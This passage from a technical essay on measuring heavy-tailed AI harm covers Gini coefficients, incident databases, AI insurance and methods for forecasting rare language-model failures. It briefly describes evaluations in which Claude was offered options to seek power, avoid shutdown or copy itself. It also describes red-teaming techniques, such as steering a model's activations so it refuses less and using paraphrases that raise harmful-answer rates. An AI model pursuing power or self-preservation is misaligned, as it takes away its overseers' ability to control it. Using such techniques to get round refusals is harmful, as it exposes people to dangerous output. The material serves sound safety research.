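| Median loss | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Loss that 1 output in 20 exceeds | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss that 1 in 100 exceeds | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Loss that 1 in 10,000 exceeds | 9.2 | 22 | 155 |
| Loss that 1 in a million exceeds | 14 | 59 | 3,333 |
| Share of all loss on the worst 1% of outputs | 6% | 8% | 22% |

The Pareto system looks slightly safer than the other two when judged by its median loss or its one-in-20 loss, but its one-in-a-million loss is about 240 times as large as the exponential system's.

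The exponential system's coefficient follows from the pairwise definition. An exponential distribution is memoryless, so the amount by which the larger of two losses exceeds the smaller is also exponential with a mean of 1. Dividing this mean gap by twice the mean loss gives 0.5.

For the Pareto distribution, the formula for the worst share q gives the Lorenz curve directly:

L(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^(1 − 1/α)

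The area under this curve is 1 − 1/(2 − 1/α), which simplifies to (α − 1)/(2α − 1). Subtracting twice the area from 1 gives

G = 1/(2α − 1)

The lognormal formula takes one more idea. If each loss counts in proportion to its size, the normal distribution of the logarithms keeps its width but moves up by σ standard deviations. The Lorenz curve is therefore L(p) = Φ(z − σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and z is the point at which Φ(z) = p. The area under the curve is the chance that one standard normal number is at least σ smaller than another. The difference between two such numbers has a standard deviation of √2, so the area is Φ(−σ/√2), and

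G = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1

A coefficient of 0.5 requires Φ(σ/√2) = 0.75, which gives σ = 0.954.

A tester who knows the family of distributions can use these formulas to calculate the shape parameter from the Gini coefficient. For a Pareto distribution, α = (1 + 1/G)/2, and α and the mean together determine every extreme. Without knowing the family, a tester can't tell from the mean and the Gini coefficient which of two systems has the worse extremes. At a mean of 1, a Pareto system with a Gini coefficient of 0.4 has a one-in-a-million loss of about 1,150, compared with about 141 for a lognormal system with a coefficient of 0.6.

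This happens because the coefficient weights the loss at quantile p by 2p − 1, which rises only from 0.90 at the 95th percentile to 0.9998 at the 99.99th, while the Pareto system's losses grow from 2.5 to 155. Since the weights hardly change in the far tail, extreme losses affect the coefficient only through their share of the total, and a very rare loss can be enormous but still make up little of that total.

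Suppose one output in a million from the exponential system now causes a loss of 10,000. The average loss rises from 1 to 1.01, the Gini coefficient from 0.500 to 0.505, and the share of total loss from the worst 1% of outputs from 5.6% to 6.5%. A tail share separates the three systems in the table better than the Gini coefficient does, but it too barely responds to changes far beyond its cut-off. Estimating such extremes requires other tools, mainly from extreme value theory.

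### Why the usual estimate runs low

Heavy tails make the Gini coefficient hard to estimate accurately, even when it is the right measure to use. Fontanari and colleagues simulated samples from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, whose true Gini coefficient is 0.833, and applied the standard pairwise formula. Taleb and Douady did the same for the share of the total that comes from the worst 1%.

| Losses in the sample | Average estimate of the Gini coefficient | Average estimate of the worst-1% share |
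|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.711 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.750 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 0.775 | 54% |
| 1 million | 0.790 | 58% |
| 10 million | 0.802 | 59% |
| True value | 0.833 | 66% |

Most samples lack the largest losses, so they make losses look more even than they are. The few samples that contain a gigantic loss don't offset this on average, because that loss counts towards the total as well as the tail, so the measured tail share or Gini coefficient can't exceed 1.

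Taleb and Douady stress that repeating the test doesn't remove this bias. Ten tests of 1,000 losses each would give an average worst-1% share of about 41%, while pooling the same 10,000 losses would give about 49%. They also warn that the bias can look like a real change. If an AI service's traffic grows tenfold and its losses have a tail like this one, its losses will seem more concentrated even though the system is the same.

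The bias is in the opposite direction for rare pass/fail failures, because chance makes them look more concentrated than they are. A log of rare failures with very unequal losses can have both biases, and they won't necessarily cancel out.

Fontanari and colleagues recommend fitting a distribution first and calculating the coefficient from its parameters. For Pareto losses, this means estimating α by maximum likelihood and using 1/(2α − 1). With α = 1.2, the standard formula needs about 80 million losses to land within 0.02 of the truth as often as the fitted estimate does with 100. (That isn't often. By their formula for its accuracy, the fitted estimate misses by more than 0.02 about 87% of the time.)

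Where a full fit isn't possible, they suggest a correction. The distribution of estimates is skewed, so the most likely estimate is lower than the mean, and the correction adds the difference between the two. It has the largest effect in samples of up to about 1,000, but it also requires an estimate of α, and they advise using the correction cautiously.

Both remedies bring back the difficulty with the three systems. A fitted Pareto coefficient is accurate if the losses follow a Pareto distribution, but a tester with a few hundred losses usually can't be sure that they do. Uncertainty about α also adds bias. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the worst 1% of losses have an expected share of about 30% of the total loss, but a tester who plugs in the average α of 1.5 gets 22%.

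### A trial on errors in chemistry

Pernot and Savin tested whether the Gini coefficient can indicate a risk of large errors. They collected 83 sets of errors from eight published comparisons of methods that compute chemical properties, such as the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms. Each set covered between 135 and 6,211 substances.

The Gini coefficient of the absolute errors is ambiguous because it depends on both the shape of the error distribution and its bias. If errors have a normal distribution centred on zero, the coefficient is 0.41. If the method instead overestimates by five standard deviations on average, the errors are all large but similar in size, so the coefficient drops to about 0.11. A bias can therefore offset the increase in the coefficient caused by a heavy tail.

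For error distributions with a single peak, Pernot and Savin concluded that a Gini coefficient below 1/3 probably indicates bias, and one above 0.41 probably indicates a longer tail than the normal distribution's. They call the range between these values, where the coefficient supports neither conclusion, a "blind zone".

Their remedy is to subtract the most common error, the mode, from every error before taking absolute values. This removes most of the bias without changing the shape of the errors' distribution. After centring, all the coefficients were above about 0.4, and the ten highest, from 0.55 to 0.66, belonged to methods with lopsided errors, long tails or both. One of the ten was SLATM-L2, a machine-learning method with a coefficient of 0.61. MP2, a conventional method with almost normally distributed errors, had a coefficient of 0.42. SLATM-L2 had the lowest mean error of the three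 methods in its comparison, so a chemist who looked only at mean errors would have chosen it without knowing about its tail.

This is evidence that the coefficient can work as an alarm, but only for moderately rare errors. Pernot and Savin's measure of tail weight compares the middle 95% of errors with the middle 50%, so errors rarer than about one in 40 don't affect it. They also set the alarm threshold at 0.5, close to the median of their own data, so it goes off for roughly half the methods. In one data set, the alarm had more to do with the reference values than with the methods. Removing six substances, some with unreliable measurements, made a large difference.

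Centring can also discard useful information. Pernot and Savin describe two normal error distributions that both have a mean absolute error of 1 and a centred coefficient of 0.41. In one, 5% of absolute errors exceed 1.16, and in the other, 5% exceed 2.46. These figures are consistent with one method that is almost always wrong by about 1 and another whose errors scatter around zero. Without centring, their coefficients would be about 0.06 and 0.41, so only the ordinary coefficient distinguishes them here. Pernot and Savin therefore recommend also reporting a high quantile of the errors.

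Centring data by subtracting the mode is useful for errors that can be too high or too low, but it adds little when measuring harm caused by AI systems. Harm is never negative and its most common value is usually zero, in which case subtracting the mode changes nothing.

### Concentration in recorded AI incidents

Two recent studies have applied indices related to the Gini coefficient to records of actual harm, but neither index measures how much of the total harm comes from the worst incidents.

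In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation records a type of harm and a group that suffered it, such as workers or users. The annotations don't give amounts of harm, so Vei and colleagues ranked the nine groups by the assumed severity of harm to each, from artists (least severe) to the general public (most severe).

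Their index, AIH, is the area under a curve that plots the rank, divided by the number of ranks M, against the cumulative share of annotations. This area works out as

AIH = (average rank − ½) / M

The index is therefore an average severity on a scale from 0 to 1. AIH is 0.5 if all the annotations for one type of harm fall on the fifth of the nine groups, and also if they are spread evenly over all nine. It doesn't distinguish these two cases, although Vei and colleagues describe it as a measure of concentration.

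Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harms at 0.73. Financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51. These results depend on the ranking of the groups, which the researchers chose for illustration. Swapping up to five pairs of neighbouring groups hardly changed the order of the harm types. But across all possible rankings, the score for political and economic harms ranges from 0.13 to 0.86. The score of 0.85 is close to the maximum because the groups that most often suffer such harms are also near the top of the chosen ranking.

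Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed severity ratings for 1,498 incidents from MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*. A language model reads reports of each incident and rates its severity for ten types of harm. The ratings in the data range from 0 to 5, where 1 means negligible and 5 catastrophic. Each type of harm has three ratings, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description.

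A Lorenz zonoid extends the Lorenz curve to several quantities at once. Giudici and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. For one type of harm, count the incidents at each severity level from 1 to 5, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm.
2. Take every possible subset of the five levels. There are 32, including the empty one.
3. For each subset, plot a point whose coordinates are its share of the levels and its shares of the direct, indirect and inferred counts.
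4. The zonoid is the smallest convex body that contains all the points.

If the incidents were spread evenly over the five levels, the zonoid would collapse to a line. The more they cluster on a few levels, the fatter it becomes. One index that goes with it, the relative distance-Gini, is the average distance between pairs of levels after dividing each count by its mean:

R = (1 / 2dn²) Σᵢ Σⱼ √[ Σₛ (aᵢₛ − aⱼₛ)² / āₛ² ]

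Here n is the number of levels (five), d is the number of ratings (three), aᵢₛ is the number of incidents at level i for rating s, and āₛ is the mean of aᵢₛ over the levels.

The units in this calculation are severity levels, not incidents or people. The index shows whether incidents share the same severity rating, so R would be 0.462 whether all incidents were negligible or all were catastrophic.

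| Type of harm | Direct AIH | Average direct rating, calculated from AIH | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 1.01 | 0.459 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |

Environmental harm has the highest distance-Gini because almost every incident is rated negligible for it. MIT reports that only one incident has a higher rating for direct environmental damage. Malicious content has the lowest distance-Gini because its ratings vary more, and it has the highest average direct severity of the ten types. A second index, based on the volume of the zonoid, ranks the ten types in exactly the reverse order of their average direct severity.

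Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity or more people affected. They still suggest that the highest-scoring types of harm may deserve closer examination when setting priorities. Their own figures give little support for that, because on these data a high score mostly means that few incidents involved that type of harm.

### What ratings and reports leave out

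No index based on ratings from 0 to 5 could show a heavy tail, because the largest rating is only five times the rating for negligible harm, whereas one real loss can be millions of times another. Of the 1,498 incidents, 1,166 have a direct financial rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5. If the ratings were amounts, those ten would account for about 2.5% of the total, but they might account for nearly all of the money lost.

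The top level of a severity scale is usually open-ended. An older scale in the AI Incident Database, the collection behind the MIT tracker, used "severe" when a small number of people died and the highest level when many did, so an accident that killed 50 people and one that killed 50,000 would get the same rating. The scale also rated near-deaths the same as deaths.

The automated ratings also have limits. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented the rating tool as a proof of concept. The tracker's "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. The tracker also rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harm that builds up over many events, such as lost jobs.

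Incident databases are also selective. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out that, without reporting rules, developers and the companies that use their systems have little incentive to disclose harms that could expose them to lawsuits or bad publicity. Small harms may go unreported because nobody considers them news.

If larger losses are more likely to be reported, the tail will look heavier than it is. Suppose a loss 100 times as large is ten times as likely to enter the database. The chance of reporting then grows with the square root of the loss, which lowers the apparent tail exponent by 0.5. Losses with a true exponent of 2.2, and so a finite variance, would seem to have an exponent of 1.7 and an infinite variance. If companies keep their worst failures secret, the tail will look lighter than it is. An analyst can't correct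 for either bias without knowing how reporting depends on the size of the loss.

### What insurers know about AI losses

Insurance claims are the most promising data for estimating a tail because they record losses in money. However, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) reports that no systematic claim histories exist yet for AI agents. It therefore assumes loss sizes based on scenarios. It uses cyber insurance claims, software failures and AI incident reports to check whether those sizes are plausible, not to estimate how often AI agents cause losses.

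Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explain part of the gap. They estimate that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sits in older policies that don't mention AI, such as cyber and general liability cover. Insurers with such policies often don't ask customers about their use of AI. They also tend to keep claims data to themselves, even where competition law lets them share it. (Trout works for a company that specializes in insuring AI, which gives the company an interest in a larger market, although the report's many co-authors include academics and staff of AI developers.)

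The company estimates from public data that incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, but the largest losses seem to have grown. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, which it blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families were also suing AI companies for wrongful death.

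Trout and colleagues read this as a sign of thickening tails. The evidence is consistent with that, but the largest loss on record would grow even if the distribution stayed the same, because more incidents give more chances of an extreme loss. With α = 1.5, four times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss about 2.5 times as large. The researchers consider the data on incident rates too noisy for strong conclusions.

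A more convincing reason to expect heavy tails is that three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could hit thousands of insured businesses at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the yearly total is about $100 million and rarely exceeds $130 million. If they all come from one shared fault, there is no loss in 99 years out of 100 and a $10 billion loss in the other.

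The Gini coefficient over businesses is misleading here. It is 0.99 in a typical year with independent losses, because 1% of businesses bear all the loss, but 0 in the disastrous year, because every business loses the same amount. In the second case the loss is concentrated in time, which an insurer would see only by comparing years.

More years of claims would normally solve such a problem, but AI systems may change too fast for that. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months, so a claim from two years ago concerns a very different product. They propose a shared database of incidents, near misses and claims. To help estimate tails, it would have to record the amounts of small losses as well as large ones, and how much each insured business used AI. Even then, insurers would probably have to combine it with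 tests of current systems, because measuring a heavy tail takes a great many losses and each generation of models produces only a limited number before the next one replaces it.

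## Forecasting the worst failures from an evaluation sample

Suppose one input in 100,000 is of a kind that always makes a system fail badly. An evaluation of 10,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of containing none. In 100 million uses, the system will receive about 1,000 such inputs.

If an evaluation misses these inputs, no concentration measure calculated on it can reflect them, because the results would be the same if the inputs did not exist. Even in the one evaluation in ten that includes such an input, the measure barely changes. If the system also has 100 ordinary failures, one more lowers the Gini coefficient for single pass/fail runs from 0.9900 to 0.9899. A tester would need about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one such input.

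An evaluation that finds no severe failures is also weak reassurance. If 10,000 random prompts produce none, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 30,000 severe failures in 100 million uses. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent in deployment because people use the models so much.

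Two prompts that both passed a test might have failure probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion, a difference that a pass/fail result doesn't show. Several recent methods measure these small probabilities and use them to forecast failures that did not occur in the evaluation.

### Harmful answers that are rare for each prompt

A failure can be rare even when the prompt is common. If a model receives a million requests a day and each request has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the model gives one harmful answer a day on average. The chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% on any day and 99.9% over a week.

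Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often repeating a request brings out such answers. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training. For each request they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely next word, then 10,000 answers by ordinary random sampling.

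| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one most-likely answer | Requests with at least one in 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request gives Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the same score, but their tails are different.

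Generating 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce it with importance sampling, the kind of reweighting that Kim and colleagues used to choose arithmetic problems, but apply it to a model's answers instead of its prompts. They make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations so that it refuses less often. They then draw answers from this version and give a harmful answer less weight the more likely the unsafe version is to produce it compared with the original model.

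The unsafe version must stay close to the original. Otherwise, most of its harmful answers will be ones the original would almost never give, and the estimate will be noisy. The researchers therefore blend the two models, or have the original finish an answer the unsafe version began. They choose the settings with the cross-entropy method.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers while needing 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, the method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison is less informative for rarer answers, because 10,000 ordinary answers often include none of them. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and it relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

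Small changes in wording had large effects. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and 1 in 700 with the worst paraphrase. A low failure probability on one prompt is therefore little evidence that close variants also have a low one, much as in the studies of arithmetic and simple visual tasks.

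Angell and colleagues then used the 7,725 paraphrases to forecast the worst failure probability among new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, then

chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of evaluation prompts exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The researchers put a random 30% of the paraphrases in the evaluation set and treated the rest as deployment. The forecasts were close to the observed results.

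This was a fairly easy test. If the split ignored which paraphrases belonged to the same request, nearly every deployment prompt had another paraphrase of its request in the evaluation set. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than the evaluation contained. If no evaluation prompt exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, however many prompts the model will receive.

### More prompts do not replace more runs

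Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that a tester who can't do thousands of runs per prompt generally can't compensate by testing more prompts. If p is a prompt's failure probability, a test with n runs per prompt can determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, and nothing else about how p varies. One run per prompt gives only the average failure rate. A second run adds the average of p², which distinguishes the concentrated system from the even one.

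Suppose 90% of prompts produce no harmful answer in 16 runs. After 1,000 runs, that share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 90%. It would be about 0.1% (0.9^(1,000/16)) if every prompt had the same failure probability of about 0.7% per run, and 90% if a tenth of the prompts always failed and the rest never did.

The full counts for each prompt narrow this range, since the two extremes would produce very different numbers of repeat failures, but they may still leave a lot of uncertainty. Singh and Singh used existing data in which Llama 3 models had attempted each of a set of mathematics and programming problems 10,000 times. They calculated what a tester could learn from 16 attempts per problem, even with an unlimited supply of similar problems. The share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts remained uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst.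 With 64 attempts per problem, the uncertainty fell to about 3% for the competition mathematics problems.

Forecasts for more attempts than were run therefore depend on an assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* assumes a beta distribution, partly because the usual alternative, a straight line on a logarithmic plot, can follow the wrong trend. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.5/k + 0.01/k^0.25. The second term is smaller at first but eventually dominates. A line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts would forecast 0.007% of problems unsolved after 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 0.105%, about 15 times as high.

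The beta distribution can also fail. In one of the four cases that Singh and Singh examined, it understated the share of unsolved problems by a factor of at least 85 under one of their two methods for estimating the true success rates.

### Extending a line through the highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over the number of prompts instead. Their method can forecast failure probabilities higher than any in the evaluation. It has five steps:

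1. Estimate the failure probability p of each of the M evaluation prompts.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Keep the ten highest scores, and treat the i-th highest as the score that a share i/(M + 1) of all prompts exceeds.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log(share) = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, set the share to 1/n. The forecast score is ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability by p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

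If p is written as 10^(−d), the line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies d by the same factor. Suppose an evaluation of about 1,000 prompts gives the first two rows of this table. Between them, d falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is 2/3.

| How rare the prompt is | Its failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
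| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

If the tester had run each evaluation prompt once, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. The scores still show that the worst prompts get much worse as the number of prompts grows.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a line. For a wide range of distributions, the highest of many independent values approximately follows one of three patterns. Under one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of scores above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores follow this pattern, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

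### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information on 19 topics. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each topic. The researchers tested two Claude models and the base models behind them, with evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or of a key word in it, since they could read either directly from the model without generating thousands of answers.

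They compared the method with a lognormal alternative, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores and calculates the extremes from its mean and standard deviation. The table gives average errors as powers of ten, so an error of 2 means a forecast was off by a factor of 100.

| What the method forecasts | Line through the ten highest scores | Lognormal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability among the deployment prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
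| Share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure if each prompt runs once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The deployments in the last row contained up to 500,000 prompts. The chance of at least one failure could be high even when no prompt had a high failure probability, because many small probabilities add up.

The line was clearly better, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For the highest failure probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method therefore works well most of the time but occasionally fails badly, which is a problem for a tool meant to prevent rare disasters.

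Jones and colleagues also tested a less adversarial setting. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The line's forecasts of the share of instructions that would make the model prefer such an option were off by an average of 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.10 for the lognormal fit. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

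None of these tests reached the scale of a real deployment, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would require running all of them. The evaluation and deployment prompts also came from the same source, so the tests don't show what happens when users change their behavior or attackers adapt to the model.

### Forecasts that are too low and too high

Underestimating the highest failure probability can lead a developer to release a dangerous system, while overestimating it may only delay a safe one. The line underestimated it 34% of the time and the lognormal fit 72% of the time, so the line is also the safer of the two.

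Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, build this difference into the way they score estimates. If q is the true probability and p the estimate, their penalty is

penalty = ∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt

with the integral running from q to p. The constant ε is tiny and keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. A larger α punishes underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε close to zero, an estimate that is ten times too low costs 6.7 and one that is ten times too high costs 1.4.

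"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares several methods for estimating how likely a small language model is to choose a particular word or word fragment as its top choice. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for inputs producing the chosen word or fragment often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which in a safety test would wrongly suggest that a failure cannot happen.

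Their own method avoids most of these zeros by splitting one very rare event into a chain of more common ones. A chain of nine steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, has a probability of 1 in a billion, but a tester can estimate each step with a modest sample. This method had the least bias and performed best or nearly best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better.

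In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) reasonably object to preferring overestimates, because an overestimate of unknown size isn't a reliable safety margin. They prefer an accurate forecast, to which a developer can add whatever margin seems right. That seems the better aim if an accurate forecast is possible.

### Why forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum analyzed the errors of the straight-line method. They split the gap between the forecast score and the highest score in deployment into three main parts:

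forecast − actual = rank noise + curvature − missing rare inputs

Rank noise comes from step 3. The method treats the highest of 999 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but in a particular evaluation it might be a one-in-300 or one-in-5,000 score. With ten scores, this makes forecasts too high on average. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from a scale factor that depends on how spread out the model's highest scores are.

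If the true tail is curved, a straight-line forecast will be too high when very high scores become rarer faster than the line implies, and too low when they do so more slowly.

Missing rare inputs can only make a forecast too low. If the evaluation contains no example of the worst kind of input, as in the situation at the start of this section, the line describes only the other kinds, and drawing it better would not help. Schwarzer and Niekum note that common inputs may provide almost no information about how a model handles rare ones, in which case no method that uses only common inputs can succeed.

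They tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The score was based on the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no clear trend with model size.

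These figures show that the method can fail on natural prompts, but they come from a severe test. Each evaluation had only 44 prompts, and the factors describe the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst. With 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the researchers found that forecasts were too high on average for four of five natural scores, which included response length and a toxicity rating. Some scores seem to have an upper limit, and the line continues past it.

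Even the direction of the error can depend on the size of the evaluation. Forecasts of the probability that one small model would begin a response with an offensive word, made on a broader set of prompts, were on average too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the method by always adjusting its forecasts in the same direction.

### Training a model to fail predictably

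Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. Their training repeats four steps:

1. Split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation part and a large deployment part.
2. Fit the line to the highest scores in the evaluation part.
3. Measure how far the line misses the highest scores in the deployment part.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the squared error, using only the parts of the adjustment that would lower a risk score.

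The restriction in step 4 matters because a model can also become predictable by failing more often. In a trial without the restriction, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%.

One experiment used a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Attacks that an algorithm had optimized against the model made up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The typical forecast had been wrong by a factor of nearly 60, and after training it was wrong by a factor of less than 2. Training the model directly to keep the password reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

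In the other main experiment, the researchers trained an agent to cross a grid while avoiding traps, which appeared in only about 0.15% of the layouts. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as simply training the agent to perform better, which reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after the researchers added a correction learned from other sets of layouts, reducing the error by a factor of 52 compared with 26.

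Large improvements in the forecast came with large changes to the model. In the password game, the highest probability of revealing the password fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the trained model was both safer and easier to forecast. When the researchers limited how much the model could change, the forecast's squared error fell by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Their first attempts on the toxic prompts had left the models answering ordinary questions mostly with asterisks.

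Training against a risk score can also lower the score without making the failure less frequent. The password score covered only the first word or word fragment of a reply, so a model could have revealed the password later in the reply. The researchers checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original version revealed the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

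The remedy still depends on knowing which inputs to train on. The model could learn to handle the optimized attacks and the layouts with traps better because its training inputs included examples of both. A developer who has never seen the one-in-100,000 kind of input can't include it in training.

### What a forecast uses and a Gini coefficient does not

A Gini coefficient depends on every unit's loss relative to the average, whereas the line uses only the ten highest scores and depends on their absolute level. If an update multiplied every failure probability in the earlier example by ten, the Gini coefficient and all the tail shares would stay the same, but the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would rise from 1 in 60 to 1 in 12. If an update instead halved the failure probability of every prompt outside the top ten, the Gini coefficient would rise and the forecast would not change.

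Jones and colleagues' test of a lognormal alternative comes closest to testing forecasts from the whole distribution. The lognormal's forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a threshold were typically wrong by a factor of about 4,500, compared with about 6 for the line. They tested only one distribution this way, and another might do better. A Gini coefficient alone would be an even weaker starting point, since distributions with the same mean and coefficient can have very different extremes.

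Larger evaluations also improved the line more than the lognormal fit. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the line's average error for the highest failure probability by 0.68 powers of ten, but the lognormal fit's by only 0.08. Most of the extra prompts are ordinary ones, which improve the lognormal fit mainly in the middle of the distribution. The line is fitted to the ten highest scores, which lie further into the tail when the sample is larger.

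Using so few scores makes the line sensitive to chance, so a tester should do extra runs on the prompts that determine it. Jones and colleagues suggest stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to score among the highest. Deliberate searches for harmful behavior can target kinds of input that a random sample misses, but they don't show how often those inputs occur. They may find a failure too rare to matter in practice, or miss a common one because they didn't cover the inputs that cause it.

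## Whether average safety scores hide dangerous tails

Even when an evaluation includes a system's worst failures, an average over all the results might hide them. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) argue in *SHARP* that this happens with language models. They tested eleven models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects and concluded that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their worst-case behavior. Their published figures give this claim little support, because the models rank in almost the same order by average risk as by tail risk.

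### How SHARP scores harm

Each model answered each prompt once. Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated every answer without knowing which model had written it. SHARP, short for Social Harm Analysis via Risk Profiles, turns the ratings into one number per answer:

1. Each judge's ratings become four scores between 0 and 1, for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information.
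2. For each of the four, SHARP combines the judges' scores X₁, X₂ and X₃ as 0.2 × log[(e^(X₁/0.2) + e^(X₂/0.2) + e^(X₃/0.2))/3]. The result lies between their average and the highest of them. If two judges give 0 and the third gives 0.9, it is 0.68, while the plain average is 0.3.
3. The four results, h₁ to h₄, give a combined harm score H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄).
4. The log-risk is L = −log(1 − H).

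H would be the chance of at least one kind of harm if the four scores were independent probabilities. Abhishek and colleagues stress that the scores are not, and that H is only a way of combining ratings. H also quickly approaches its maximum of 1, reaching 0.94 when all four scores are 0.5 and 0.998 when all four are 0.8. The log-risk separates these cases better, with values of 2.8 and 6.4.

The main SHARP measure is the tail average of the log-risk, the mean over the worst 5% of a model's prompts.

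### The average and the tail rank the models alike

The paper gives each model's mean log-risk and tail average. The last two columns of this table are calculated from those two figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | Mean log-risk | Average over the worst 5% of prompts | Average over the other 95% | Worst-5% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
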